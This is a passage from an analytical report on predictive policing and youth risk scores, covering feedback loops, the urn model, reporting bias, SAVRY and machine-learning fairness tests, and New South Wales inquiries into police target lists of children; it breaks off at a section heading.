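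The size of that gap is uncertain. The arrest rates were national while the records came from one county, and the researchers had to assume how the missing offences were spread across the group because nobody knows which individuals committed them. For children the gap could be larger or smaller, depending on whom police stop and for what. The basic problem still applies to them, since a tool that treats people with the same record alike can still treat people who behaved the same way differently.

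### Two boys

Two boys behave in the same way. One is on a target list and officers stop him ten times a month, while they stop the other once a month. If 5% of stops create a record, the listed boy can expect six records by the end of the year (120 stops × 5%) and the other boy 0.6. The listed boy has a 0.2% chance of ending the year with no records, and the other boy has a 54% chance.

If those records raise the listed boy's score, he stays on the list and the stops continue. This creates a feedback loop in which predictions direct police attention, that attention produces records, and the records feed later predictions. The loop can arise even if officers are not prejudiced and treat the two boys identically at each stop. Unequal numbers of stops can also exaggerate a real difference in behaviour. If the listed boy really misbehaved twice as often, so that 10% of his stops created a record,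 he would have twelve records to the other boy's 0.6, a twentyfold difference.

The loop also spoils the obvious test of the list. Imagine that police had picked the names by lot from boys who all behave alike. By the end of the year nearly every listed boy would have a record, compared with 46% of the rest, and an analyst who checked the list against the records would conclude that it was very good at finding troublemakers. (This leaves aside whether frequent stops change how a boy behaves, which is a separate question.)

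Police records may also have distorted predictions in Chicago, where police kept a Strategic Subject List of people judged likely to shoot someone or be shot. According to *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), officers allegedly used it as an informal list of suspects, and it predicted arrest rather than involvement in gun violence.

### Drug crime in Oakland

Researchers have mostly studied feedback loops in software that forecasts where crime will happen. The best-known study, *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), examined drug crime in Oakland, California. It combined a national health survey with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matched the city's demographics, to estimate how many people in each grid square took illegal drugs. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, but two largely non-white, low-income areas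 had about 200 times as many recorded drug arrests as the places outside them.

Lum and Isaac then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police forces, on the Oakland police data. For each square, the algorithm calculates

expected crime = background rate + Σ θω × e^(−ω × time since each recorded crime)

Each recorded crime raises the forecast for its square by an amount set by θ, and the increase fades at a rate set by ω. When Lum and Isaac replayed 2011 day by day, the software would have sent extra patrols to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal. The software was reproducing the pattern in the records, with no feedback involved at this stage.

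In one simulation of this feedback, researchers assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the software sent them, and added those crimes to the next day's data. The gap between predicted crime in the targeted map squares and in the rest kept growing. Because the 20% was an assumption, the simulation shows what happens if extra patrols uncover extra crime, but not how much they uncover.

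PredPol objected that it didn't forecast drug crime or use arrest data. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data were crime reports, including incidents without an arrest. She and Isaac chose to study drug crime because health surveys offered an independent measure of drug use. Critics also pointed out that people don't always take drugs at home, which weakens the comparison with where users live. This problem doesn't affect the feedback test, which would give the same kind of result even if the survey estimates were wrong.

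The Markup's *The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software* (2021) reported persistent race and income gaps between the neighbourhoods that PredPol's algorithm targeted and those it didn't, across more than 5.9 million predictions. Those gaps could reflect real differences in crime, biased records or both.

### The urn model

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) worked out mathematically when such a feedback loop runs away. They modelled one officer and two neighbourhoods using an urn, in which red balls stand for recorded crimes in neighbourhood A and black balls for recorded crimes in B.

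1. Each morning the officer draws a ball, notes the colour and puts it back. The colour decides where to patrol.
2. The officer finds a crime there with a probability equal to the neighbourhood's true crime rate.
3. If the officer finds one, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The neighbourhood without a patrol adds nothing.

If the two crime rates are equal, the share of red balls eventually settles at a random level that depends on the starting balls and the early draws. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final split is equally likely, so the department could end up sending 90% of its patrols to one of two identical neighbourhoods and never discover the mistake.

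If the crime rates differ at all, the neighbourhood with more crime eventually gets every patrol. Ensign and her co-authors give the example of rates of 10% and 11%, where a fair division would send about 52% of patrols to the second neighbourhood but the urn model ends up sending 100%. This can take a very long time, because each colour grows in proportion to the balls already there, like savings at slightly different interest rates. Starting from 100 balls of each colour, the department would typically have to log well over a billion crimes before the second neighbourhood reached 90%. The takeover was much faster in a simulation with Oakland's drug data, where the rates were further apart and old records gradually expired. When the busiest area was paired with the second busiest, a fair division would have given it 57% of patrols, but it was getting all of them within 1,000 days.

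Crimes reported by residents weaken the loop, because they enter the data wherever the officer happens to be. In the model, A's final share of patrols, x, solves

Δx² − (Δ + R)x + r = 0

Here Δ is B's rate of police-discovered crime minus A's, R is the rate of resident-reported crime in both areas together, and r is A's part of R. Each is multiplied by the weight given to that kind of record. If the two kinds count equally and both track true crime, the busiest Oakland area gets about 60% of patrols instead of the 57% that would match its share of crime. In the 10% and 11% example, the second neighbourhood gets 53.6% instead of 52.4%. Ensign and her co-authors stress that an error remains, and PredPol itself still seemed prone to runaway feedback when they simulated it with mixed data. But in the urn model, at least, the extreme result occurs only when police discoveries are the sole source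 of information.

Their correction adds a second draw. After finding a crime, the officer draws another ball and logs the crime only if its colour differs from the first. If 90% of patrols go to A, the department keeps about 10% of the crimes it discovers there and 90% of those it discovers in B, which cancels the difference in patrols. The department only has to filter the data, not change the forecasting software. It could get the same effect by keeping every record and giving less weight to those from heavily patrolled areas. In the simulations, the corrected urn settled near the true crime rates. The correction assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go and that residents report it accurately, and they acknowledge that it might fail otherwise.

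### Unequal reporting in Bogotá

Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova dropped the second of those assumptions. They simulated crime in Bogotá, Colombia, using a survey in which 5% to 18% of residents, depending on the district, had recently been victims of crime. The share of victims who told the police ranged from 13% to 33%. A PredPol-style model trained on about four years of simulated reports and picked 50 one-kilometre squares a day as hot spots. Patrols did not affect the data, so any distortion came from the victims' reporting alone.

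In the district of Usaquén, 18% of residents had been victims of crime but only 13% of those victims reported it, or about 2.3 reports per 100 residents. Kennedy had fewer victims (13%), but a larger share of them reported the crime (28%), or 3.6 reports per 100 residents. The model picked only about a fifth as many hot spots in Usaquén as there really were, and 26% too many in Kennedy. A square in a third district, Rafael Uribe Uribe, needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy to be picked.

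Akpinar and colleagues tried dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate. The number of hot spots per district was then roughly right, but the model often chose the wrong squares, because a single rate for a whole district doesn't show which streets the unreported crimes came from. A simpler model that averaged past crime had the same problem. The study weakens the argument that victims' reports make a forecast neutral. It also shows that victims who don't call the police get less protection, a harm that people discussing over-policing tend to miss. A youth service that relied on such reports could overlook children in places where victims report less crime.

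Human judgement doesn't reliably fix this. In *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions* (2025), González, De Martini and colleagues gave 182 Colombian police captains the number of crime reports from pairs of fictional neighbourhoods, along with access to the share of crimes that residents reported, and asked which neighbourhood had more crime. For example, 120 reports at a reporting rate of 75% imply 160 crimes, while 100 reports at 50% imply 200. The captains were right 77% of the time when the neighbourhood with more reports also had more crime, and 41% of the time when it didn't. In a version where the captains' choices raised future reporting rates, 37% fell into a self-reinforcing pattern of overprediction. Advice from an algorithm that corrected for reporting rates didn't help on average, because the captains who most needed it overruled it.

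### Ordinary hot-spot policing as the alternative

Police used crime maps long before they bought forecasting software, so a fair test should compare the two. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) used Baltimore crime records to compare PredPol's method with simple maps of past crime. It simulated 300 days under eight combinations of officer numbers, crime types and reporting. Both approaches produced feedback loops. PredPol detected the most crime on average in seven of the eight settings, and in five it had the smallest gap between the shares of police in Black and white neighbourhoods.

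Semsar and colleagues warn that PredPol's bias grew faster and might become worse over a longer period. On one of their measures of racial bias, however, a map using only the past month's crimes worsened fastest in most settings. In some runs the drift was towards white neighbourhoods, which is hard to reconcile with any claim that feedback always works against Black residents. Feedback amplifies whatever imbalance the local records contain. In many cities that imbalance will be against Black residents, but this has to be checked for each city.

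### The Los Angeles trial

The main field evidence on the other side comes from a randomized trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between 2011 and 2013. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed the arrests. Each day officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. A random draw decided whether the boxes came from PredPol's method or from a police analyst, and the officers didn't know which. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

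The ethnic make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days, either across the divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). Total arrests in each division barely changed. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on algorithm days, but reported crime there was about two to three times as high, so arrests per reported crime stayed level or fell.

| Division | Arrests in boxes, analyst → algorithm | Black share of those arrests | Arrests per 100 reported crimes |
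|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 → 61 | 6% → 15% | 14.9 → 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 → 57 | 26% → 26% | 7.0 → 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 → 208 | 70% → 76% | 10.3 → 10.7 |

The trial is evidence that replacing an analyst with the algorithm did not dramatically change who was arrested. But there were few arrests inside the boxes. Even in Southwest, which had the most, the 95% margin of error on the change in the Black share of arrests runs from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 17, so the trial could have missed a shift that residents would care about.

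The study's design also limited what it could find. If the analysts and the algorithm were equally biased, the comparison would show no difference, and Brantingham and colleagues say they did not test whether arrests were biased to begin with. Semsar and her co-authors point out that the study also wasn't designed to detect a slow feedback loop. Crimes logged on an algorithm day went into the same police records that both the analysts and the algorithm could draw on later, so a loop started by one method could spread to the other. The analysis covered only arrests, which make up about 1.6% of the department's contacts with the public. Brantingham and colleagues had too little data to rule out a rise in stops and searches, though they thought one unlikely. Two of the three researchers, Brantingham and Mohler, had co-founded PredPol, which the team disclosed in the published version.

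*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) came closer to measuring the effect of sending police to a box at all. In November 2019, an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people added burglary of homes and businesses to the crimes used to generate its PredPol boxes. The software kept producing the old kind of box without showing it to officers, so Jabri could compare boxes that police received with similar ones they never saw. Serious property and violent crime fell by about three incidents per 1,000 boxes, but racial gaps in arrests widened. For serious violence, the gap widened because arrests of white people fell. There was weaker evidence that more Black people were arrested in traffic incidents.

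Jabri's results suggest that the direction of the loop depends on the crimes in the data. If patrols deter burglary, fewer burglaries are recorded and the forecast for that box falls. But the forecast rises if patrols turn up more traffic offences and the software counts them. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) explains that a trial in Pittsburgh used only serious crimes whose reporting depends less on whether police are present. According to Akpinar and her co-authors, officers there made only four arrests in 20,000 hot-spot patrols, which would add very little to a feedback loop.

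### From places to lists of people

These simulations and trials all concern places, not lists of named children. The urn model also applies to lists if each ball stands for a record on a person instead of a street. A list could behave like the runaway version or the mild one, depending on where its records come from.

Residents phone the police about burglaries whether or not a patrol is nearby, and these reports limit the feedback between where police patrol and where they record crime. A list that gives young people points for stops, suspected gang links or possession offences has much less of this outside information, since officers generate most of those entries themselves. A patrol can also deter theft on a street without speaking to anyone, but officers can hardly watch a particular boy without stopping or visiting him, and his record follows him when he moves. Brantingham and his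 co-authors were optimistic about using their method in other cities, but thought "pessimism may be warranted" if forecasts used personal information or focused on arrests and discretionary crimes.

A score that predicts only serious violence should be less distorted by police records. Stabbing victims often need hospital treatment, and a conviction requires evidence that a court accepts. Unequal reporting and detection can still distort such a score, but extra stops won't produce a stabbing conviction for a boy who hasn't stabbed anyone. Extra searches can, however, lead to more convictions for carrying a knife, because police find knives by searching people.

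Police could apply Ensign's correction to a list by dividing each person's records by the number of times they had stopped that person. In the example of the two boys, six records from 120 stops and 0.6 records from 12 stops both give a rate of 5%. To do this, a force would have to log every stop of every young person, including those in which officers found nothing.

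## Tests of youth risk scores on past cases

Researchers usually test a risk score on people whose later history is already known. They take young people from an earlier year, calculate the score each would have had from the information available then, and look up what police or courts recorded over the next few years. If high scorers turn up in those records much more often than low scorers, the score has some predictive power. Researchers can do this without waiting years for results, and before anyone uses the score to decide which children to visit.

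A careless test can make a tool look better than it is. Machine-learning models fit the quirks of the cases they are trained on, so researchers need to test them on other cases. In ten-fold cross-validation, researchers split the cases into ten parts, train the model on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each part has served as the test. A tougher test is to train the model on people born earlier and test it on people born later, because an agency that uses a score has only past cases to train it on. A questionnaire such as SAVRY doesn't have to be trained on past cases, but for a fair test, someone must have filled it in before anyone knew the outcome.

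### How SAVRY works

SAVRY lists 24 risk factors, which are historical (such as earlier violence or mistreatment in childhood), social (such as delinquent friends or poor parental management) or individual (such as impulsiveness or substance abuse). The assessor rates each factor low, moderate or high, and the manual gives benchmarks. For history of violence, no known violent acts means low, one or two means moderate, and three or more means high. The assessor also marks six protective factors, such as a strong interest in school, as present or absent.

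The assessor then gives a final rating of the risk of further violence, without a formula. Researchers who want a number often add up the ratings for the 24 risk factors, for a score between 0 and 48. Most of the research behind SAVRY concerns boys, and the manual identifies factors that may work differently for girls.

### The Catalan comparison

*Why Machine Learning May Lead to Unfairness* (Tolan, Miron and colleagues, 2019) compared SAVRY with machine learning. Its data covered all 4,753 young people who finished a juvenile sentence in Catalonia in 2010 for offences committed between the ages of 12 and 17. The comparison used only the 855 whom staff had assessed with SAVRY towards the end of their sentences. By the end of 2015, 321 of the 855 (38%) had been rearrested, which the researchers counted as reoffending.

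| Basis of the prediction | AUC |
|---|---|
| SAVRY risk factors added up | 0.64 |
| Assessor's final rating | 0.66 |
| Machine learning on SAVRY information | up to 0.66 |
| Machine learning on demographic and criminal records | up to 0.70 |
| Machine learning on both | up to 0.71 |

The gain from 0.64 to 0.71 is real but modest, and the comparison somewhat disadvantages SAVRY. Its designers meant it to predict violence, but the researchers counted any rearrest. The models were also trained on other young people in the same Catalan data, whereas nobody had adjusted SAVRY's weights to fit that data.

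Models that used records alone did slightly better than a professional assessment. This matters most to an agency that is short of staff, because no one has to carry out an assessment. But the most important inputs were largely ones a young person can't change, such as sex, nationality and age at the time of the offence. A SAVRY assessment also shows staff what they might work on, such as drug use or trouble at school.

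Tolan and her co-authors then turned each score into a yes/no flag and compared the errors by nationality and sex. They used a rule of thumb derived from American law, under which one group's error rate should be between 0.8 and 1.2 times the other's. The summed SAVRY score generally stayed within those limits, but the machine-learning models did not. Among young people who did not reoffend, the models wrongly flagged foreigners almost twice as often as Spanish nationals, and men more often than women. However, assessors using SAVRY wrongly rated Maghrebi youth (those from north-west Africa) as high risk more often than Spanish youth.

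### How much base rates explain

The groups in the Catalan data reoffended at very different rates. The numbers of people below are calculated from the percentages that Tolan and colleagues published.

| Group | Did not reoffend | Reoffended | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish nationals | 356 | 168 | 32% |
| All foreigners | 178 | 153 | 46% |
| Latin American | 86 | 69 | 45% |
| Maghrebi | 57 | 70 | 55% |
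| Male | 448 | 299 | 40% |
| Female | 86 | 22 | 20% |

Groups A and B in the earlier worked example are foreigners and Spanish nationals. In that example, precision and false negative rates were equal across the two groups, but the false positive rate was about 1.8 times as high for foreigners purely because the base rates differed. The models' near-doubling is close to that ratio, so it isn't enough on its own to show that the models treated foreigners worse than their recorded reoffending would predict.

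The finding that SAVRY was fair depends on the measure of fairness. Foreigners' summed scores averaged 16.3 and Spanish nationals' 15.3, a small gap for groups that reoffended at 46% and 32%. If SAVRY's error rates are about equal in both groups, its flags must be right more often for foreigners, because more of them reoffended. The researchers found that SAVRY did well on error-rate balance, but they did not test calibration, on which it would probably have done worse.

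The data cannot show whether SAVRY understates foreigners' risk, because their only measure of offending depends on how evenly Catalan police make arrests.

### Attempts to correct the bias

Miron, Tolan and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating causes of algorithmic bias in juvenile criminal recidivism*, studied the same 855 people again and altered the training data in two ways to find out where the disparities came from. They did not recommend either method for use.

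The first method equalised base rates by adding extra cases from a group until its reoffending rate in the training data matched the comparison group's. This lowered AUC by only about 0.01. It greatly reduced the gaps between foreigners and Spanish nationals in models that used demographic and criminal records. It made little difference in models that used only SAVRY information, so unequal base rates were not the only cause of the gaps.

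The second method was meant to remove every trace of group membership from the data. It reduced the gaps by a similar amount but lowered the AUC by about 0.06 on average. For logistic regression, which gives each factor a fixed weight and adds them up, the correction lowered the AUC from 0.72 to about 0.65 in the version that used all the information. This was roughly the summed SAVRY score's original AUC, so the correction removed nearly all of the model's advantage over the questionnaire.

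Both methods narrowed the gap partly by wrongly flagging more Spanish nationals who did not reoffend, the group that had fared better before. When the models used all the information, the second method improved the ratio without reducing wrong flags for either group.

The corrections also did not work equally well for every group. Equalising base rates for foreigners as a whole left Maghrebi youth outside the acceptable limits. In one model, it overcorrected for Latin Americans, who then did better than Spanish nationals. A correction for sex also went too far, leaving women with more wrong flags than men. Miron and colleagues suggest this may have happened because the data included only 108 women.

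### Five studies of machine learning

The Catalan work is one of the five studies in the scoping review by Argudo Palacios and Mechraoui. The AUCs ranged from 0.69 to 0.75, and the gains over each study's own baseline ranged from 0.00 to 0.09.

| Place | Young people | Structured instrument | Machine learning AUC | Comparison AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington State | 227,451 | Washington State Juvenile Court Assessment | 0.72 | 0.71 (logistic regression) |
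| Florida | 11,472 | Prevention Assessment Tool | 0.74 | 0.74 (logistic regression) |
| Japan | 5,942 | Ministry of Justice Case Assessment Tool | 0.75 | 0.67 (the tool's own score) |
| Singapore | 3,744 | YLS/CMI 2.0 | 0.69 | 0.64 (logistic regression) |
| Catalonia | 855 | SAVRY | 0.73 | 0.64 (the tool's own score) |

The two largest gains, in Japan and Catalonia, came from comparisons with the instrument's own score. In Washington and Florida, where researchers compared complex models with logistic regression, there was almost no gain. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from adjusting the weights to local data and adding more information, both of which are possible with a simple formula. In Catalonia, logistic regression reached 0.72, and the best model, which also separates the two groups with a straight line, reached 0.73.

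Singapore is the main exception. The review attributes the gain of 0.05 there to combinations of risk factors that a simple sum would miss. In Japan, three of the six methods that Mori and colleagues tried gave a significant improvement. Their paper, *The Limited Value of Machine Learning Approach to Improving Predictive Performance* (2024), still argues that the gain is worthwhile because these assessments help determine how young offenders are treated.

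The five results are close together, even though the largest sample is more than 250 times the size of the smallest. Argudo Palacios and Mechraoui take this as a sign that the data limit how well any model can predict. A teenager's life can change a lot after a single assessment, and no method can find a pattern that isn't in the records. If a complex model scores only 0.01 higher, an agency has little reason to accept one that its staff can't explain. The review also found that researchers rarely compared results between groups, and it reports only one such comparison, from Catalonia.

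### Tests by race and sex

More researchers have tested the questionnaires by race and sex, though they have measured different things. Some compare average scores. Perrault, Vincent and Guy examined SAVRY and YLS/CMI as American juvenile probation officers fill them in during their ordinary work, which few researchers had done, according to UMass Medical School's *Are risk assessments racially biased* (2017). Tolan and colleagues summarise the study as finding that SAVRY risk scores in Pennsylvania did not differ significantly by race.

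This is some reassurance that officers were not simply inflating Black teenagers' scores. But as the Catalan figures show, similar average scores can hide different rates of reoffending. A better test is whether the same score goes with the same risk in each group. YLS/CMI did less well on this test in *Risk Assessment and Juvenile Justice*, where the increase in reoffending with higher scores differed significantly between Black and white young offenders. If risk rises more steeply with score in one group than in the other, the two groups can have the same risk at no more than one score.

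Results for Indigenous youth are mixed. Palo Alto University's *How may colonialism factor into Indigenous youth risk for violence* describes a study in which SAVRY's total scores and final ratings predicted reoffending, including violent reoffending, for both sexes. Some of the scores predicted any reoffending better for white males than for Indigenous males. Indigenous youth scored higher in every area of risk, but false positives were more common among white youth, the opposite of what the researchers expected. If the researchers measured false positives as a share of all flagged youth, a higher reoffending rate among Indigenous youth could produce this result even if the tool worked equally well for both groups.

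SAVRY has also worked in some places far from where it was developed. In Chu, Goh and Chong's *The Predictive Validity of Savry Ratings for Assessing Youth Offenders in Singapore* (2015), both SAVRY and YLS/CMI predicted reoffending among 165 young men, and SAVRY did not appear to be the better predictor. Adding the protective factors did not improve on SAVRY's total risk score. Protective factors may still help someone planning support, but this result gives little reason to expect them to correct a risk score that is too high.

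The evidence for risk scores is weaker for girls than for boys. *The Utility of the YLS/CMI-SV for Assessing Youth Offenders in Singapore* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2014) followed 3,264 young people for almost five years on average. The short screening version of the YLS/CMI predicted violent, non-violent and any reoffending for males, but the results for females were mixed. Anyone using such a score for girls should treat it as less well tested, even if it predicts well for the whole sample.

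A tool can also fail for a group that evaluators may not think to check. Li, Chu and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of Childhood Maltreatment on Recidivism in Youth Offenders*, found that the YLS/CMI significantly predicted reoffending among young people in Singapore with no recorded history of maltreatment, but not among those with one. This matters because early-warning schemes tend to pick out children known to social services. However, only about 6% of the 3,744 young people, or around 225, had a recorded history of maltreatment, and a real link between score and reoffending is harder to detect in a group that small.

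### Why small groups leave so much doubt

Splitting the Catalan data by group and outcome leaves few people in some categories. The false positive rate for Maghrebi youth is based on the 57 who did not reoffend. If a model wrongly flagged 40% of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 27% to 53%. The false negative rate for women is based on only the 22 who reoffended, so a different result for one of them would change the rate by four to five percentage points.

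If a model missed half of the women who reoffended and a third of the men, even that large a difference could easily be due to chance, because there were only 22 women. The comparison between foreigners and Spanish nationals is more reliable. If their false positive rates were 40% and 21%, the ratio would be 1.9, with a margin of error from roughly 1.5 to 2.5. The main Catalan finding is therefore probably not due to chance, though its exact size is uncertain.

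Tolan and colleagues ran their models 50 times on the same 855 people, with different random splits of the data and different starting settings. The error bars in the Catalan papers show how much the results varied between runs. They don't measure the uncertainty that comes from the small number of Maghrebi teenagers in the data, and more runs would narrow the bars without reducing that uncertainty.

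Researchers would need about 370 Maghrebi youth who did not reoffend to reduce the margin of error on that 40% false positive rate to five percentage points either way. With a reoffending rate of 55%, that means around 820 Maghrebi youth in total, more than six times as many as the study had. Many youth justice services would take years to collect that many cases from one minority, and by then the early cases might no longer resemble the new ones.

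Petersen and colleagues showed that the usual measures of calibration error come out higher for small groups, even when the scores are equally accurate. If ten young people each have a 34% risk, the share who reoffend can be 30% or 40% but never 34%, so there is some measured error even if every score is right. Scores for a minority group can therefore look badly calibrated just because the group is small. The researchers propose a measure that reduces this distortion, and recommend publishing a margin of error for each group instead of a single ratio between groups.

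Palo Alto University's *SAVRY Predictive Validity in Asian Youth* reports medium to large predictive power for East and Southeast Asian Canadians. This favorable result also calls for caution because it is based on only 56 people, followed for about two years. If a fifth of them reoffended, the finding would depend on about 11 people.

### What past cases leave out

Most of these tests count rearrests or new charges, which unequal policing can distort. Some of the models' advantage over SAVRY might therefore come from predicting whom the police arrest, particularly since the models could use nationality, which isn't in the SAVRY questionnaire.

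The tests also provide very little evidence about what happens when staff use a score. The Catalan assessments took place near the end of the sentence and did not affect its length. No court or probation officer saw the machine-learning scores, and the researchers knew of no juvenile justice system that used such models. By contrast, a later audit examined models that Avon and Somerset Police in England were using. Argudo Palacios and Mechraoui cite research in which people gave too much weight to a machine's score or shifted responsibility onto it. They warn that human oversight can become a formality unless rules specify when staff may overrule a score and what reasons they must give.

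A score is harder to test once staff act on it. If a youth worker helps a high-scoring boy and he stays out of trouble, the records will show a false positive. A very effective service could therefore make its own score look useless. Extra police attention can make a score look more accurate than it is, as in the earlier example of the two boys.

### Children who have never offended

Nearly all of these young people had already offended, and earlier offences are among the best predictors of new ones. A model scoring a child with no record lacks that information and has to predict a much rarer outcome. Of the five instruments, Florida's Prevention Assessment Tool, designed for early intervention, comes closest to this situation.

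A much more direct test comes from the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales, Australia (BOCSAR). In *Predicting first criminal justice contact before age 18* (2025), Kim and Cheng used data on 259,160 people born in the state between 1998 and 2000, and on their parents. They built 415 variables from the records of seven government agencies, covering health, schooling, child protection, police contact and fines. For each age from birth to 17, they trained a model to predict a first proven offence before 18, which could be a formal caution, a youth justice conference or a court finding. They left out anyone who already had a proven offence by that age, and tested the models on the youngest fifth of the cohort.

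The AUCs, from 0.74 to 0.83, were higher than those in most of the studies of young offenders. But only 5.1% of the cohort had a proven offence before 18, and no model identified more than 21% of these children. The model that used information available at birth flagged about 950 babies a year. Of these, 454 went on to offend, a precision of 48%, but they made up only 11% of future offenders. Overall accuracy was about 95%, the same as predicting that no child would offend.

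A baby flagged at birth was over nine times as likely as the average baby to have a proven offence by 18, but much of that difference came from whether the child was Aboriginal. For the models at birth and at every age up to six, at least 99.4% of the flagged children were Aboriginal. About 26% of Aboriginal children in the cohort had a proven offence before 18, so a flagged child was less than twice as likely to have one as Aboriginal children in general.

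The models flagged 20% to 30% of Aboriginal children at most ages and fewer than 1% of other children. They wrongly flagged 10% to 20% of all Aboriginal children, or roughly 14% to 27% of those who did not go on to offend. Yet AUC and precision were about the same for both groups, so an agency that checked only those measures could have called the models fair. The models would also have missed nearly all the non-Aboriginal children who later offended, a serious failing in a scheme that offered help.

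BOCSAR also tested the common claim that more data would improve a weak model. At age ten, removing any one dataset lowered the AUC by less than 0.02, which suggests that the agencies' records largely repeat each other. School records alone did little better than guessing at that age. By 15, the models relied mostly on school suspensions and hardly used Aboriginality or sex, but they could identify very few of the young people who had yet to commit a first offence.

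## Official inquiries into police target lists of children

Tests on past cases measure how well a score predicts, but they don't show what officers do once a child's name is on a list. A watchdog with legal powers can find out by requiring a police force to hand over the selection forms, the plan for each child and the log of every contact, then checking them against each other. The most detailed inquiry of this kind was a five-year investigation by the Law Enforcement Conduct Commission, the police watchdog in New South Wales, Australia. It examined the Suspect Targeting Management Plan, which police introduced in 2000 and applied to children until October 2023.

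Under the plan, each local command picked people it expected to reoffend, and officers gave them extra attention to try to deter them. The plan was an internal policy with no basis in statute, and it gave officers no new powers.

### The campaign and the first inquiry

The investigation began partly because of a study by the Youth Justice Coalition, a network of youth workers, children's lawyers and academics. In the Justice and Equity Centre's *Policing Young People in NSW* (2017), the coalition described how young people experienced the plan and how it affected their dealings with police. Vicki Sentas, who co-wrote it, says in UNSW's *'Just the tip of the iceberg'* (2023) that the research found targets as young as 10 and 12. In November 2017, a member of the state parliament described a 15-year-old with a minor record, mostly for graffiti, whom police had stopped and searched 23 times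 in ten months. Lawyers in the west of the state later told a parliamentary committee that Aboriginal children often learned they were targets only because officers kept turning up.

Police called the coalition's study anecdotal. It relied on a small number of anonymous, undated cases, and in some of them the young person was only suspected of being on the plan. The criticism was fair, but the plan was secret and the coalition, unlike the watchdog, could not see the files, so it could hardly have done better.

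The Law Enforcement Conduct Commission published its first results in *An investigation into the formulation and use of the NSW Police Force* (2020), which covered all 429 young people whom police had put on the plan between August 2016 and August 2018. The commission concluded that the targeting appeared to have led to unreasonable, unjust and oppressive treatment. Many of the targets had a disability that police knew about, or had appeared in police records as children at risk, often from a very young age. The commission also checked court outcomes for some of them and found that many of the charges that had led to their selection had been dismissed.

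Police accepted all 15 recommendations and introduced a new version of the plan in November 2020. The second stage of the inquiry tested whether anything had changed. The Law Enforcement Conduct Commission's *An investigation into the use of the NSW Police Force Suspect Targeting* (2023) examined all 133 young people on the new version in its first six months and followed their records until February 2022.

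The 133 targets in the later group had an average age of 16, and none was under 14, the age below which police now needed an assistant commissioner's approval to target someone. In 2017 there had been 23 targets aged between 10 and 14. Campaigners had also complained, in the Justice and Equity Centre's *Legal organisations remain concerned about the impact of secret policy on children*, that police targeted some young children without ever charging them. In the later group, police in the state had charged all but one of the targets, and the exception had faced numerous charges in the neighbouring Australian Capital Territory. Of the 133, 93% had at least one charge in the most serious quarter of the national ranking of offences, and 62 had been charged with a serious assault causing injury. Although a charge does not prove guilt, police had reason to worry about most of these teenagers.

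### The Aboriginal share

The Commission counted 307 of the 429 young people in the first group (72%) as Aboriginal, a term it used to include Torres Strait Islanders. Its count included everyone whose file carried an alert for possible Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander status. Police, who used an algorithm to settle inconsistent records, counted 200 (47%). On the police's count, the share in the second group was almost the same, at 48%. The apparent fall from 72% to 48% comes from comparing different kinds of record.

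About 4.5% of the state's 12-to-25-year-olds are Aboriginal, so the disparity is very large on either count. But the general population is a poor benchmark for bias in selection, because the plan drew on young people with charges, and Aboriginal young people were already over-represented among them. Testing whether selection made the disparity worse would require comparing Aboriginal and other young people with similar charge histories. Neither the police nor the Commission did this, although the Commission thought the selection process had probably contributed.

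### How officers chose targets

The new version used software called Chimera, which gave each person a Crime Severity Index score. The score was based on Australia's National Offence Index, a list that ranks offences from the most serious to the least:

points for an offence = 185 − its rank

Murder ranks first and is worth 184 points, while common assault ranks 30th and is worth 155. Chimera normally covered the previous six months and gave the most weight to charges and less to incident reports, intelligence reports and certain court orders.

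A ranking gives the order of offences but not how far apart they are in seriousness. Under this formula, two charges of common assault outweigh one of murder. The score therefore depended much more on how many charges police had laid than on how serious they were. The median score in the group was 953, roughly what six charges of common assault would produce.

The software could also count one incident several times. If police wrote a report about a fight and then laid two charges, it counted all three records. Police admitted the double counting and said they allowed for it by showing police commands only people who scored above 400. But a cut-off doesn't correct an error that inflates some people's scores more than others', and three assault charges from a single fight would be enough to put someone above 400.

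The software also didn't use court outcomes, so a charge still counted after a magistrate had dismissed it. Police replied that cases take a long time and that children's courts often dismiss charges to divert a child, even when the offending was real. They argued that waiting for convictions would have made early intervention impossible. That is a reasonable argument for counting a new charge, but it doesn't explain why police left the score unchanged after a dismissal.

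Despite these defects, the score had limited influence. In a police survey in March 2023, no intelligence officer relied on the score alone. Most combined it with local knowledge, and between a quarter and a third used only local knowledge. Of the 128 young people whose scores the Commission could see, 38 scored below 400 and five scored zero. Officers had to justify each choice in writing, but for 11 of those 38 the justification didn't match the young person's charges. In one entry, an officer recorded a belief that a boy was committing crime but didn't name the type.

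Officers also had to complete a checklist of seven yes/no questions about topics such as recent violence, family instability, truancy and mental health. They filled it in after choosing the young person and without asking the family, so it could not help them decide whether the plan was suitable. Of the 124 young people with a completed checklist, 120 had a history of alcohol or drug abuse and 88 had an unstable family. Officers could have used these answers to consider treatment or family support.

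### What officers did

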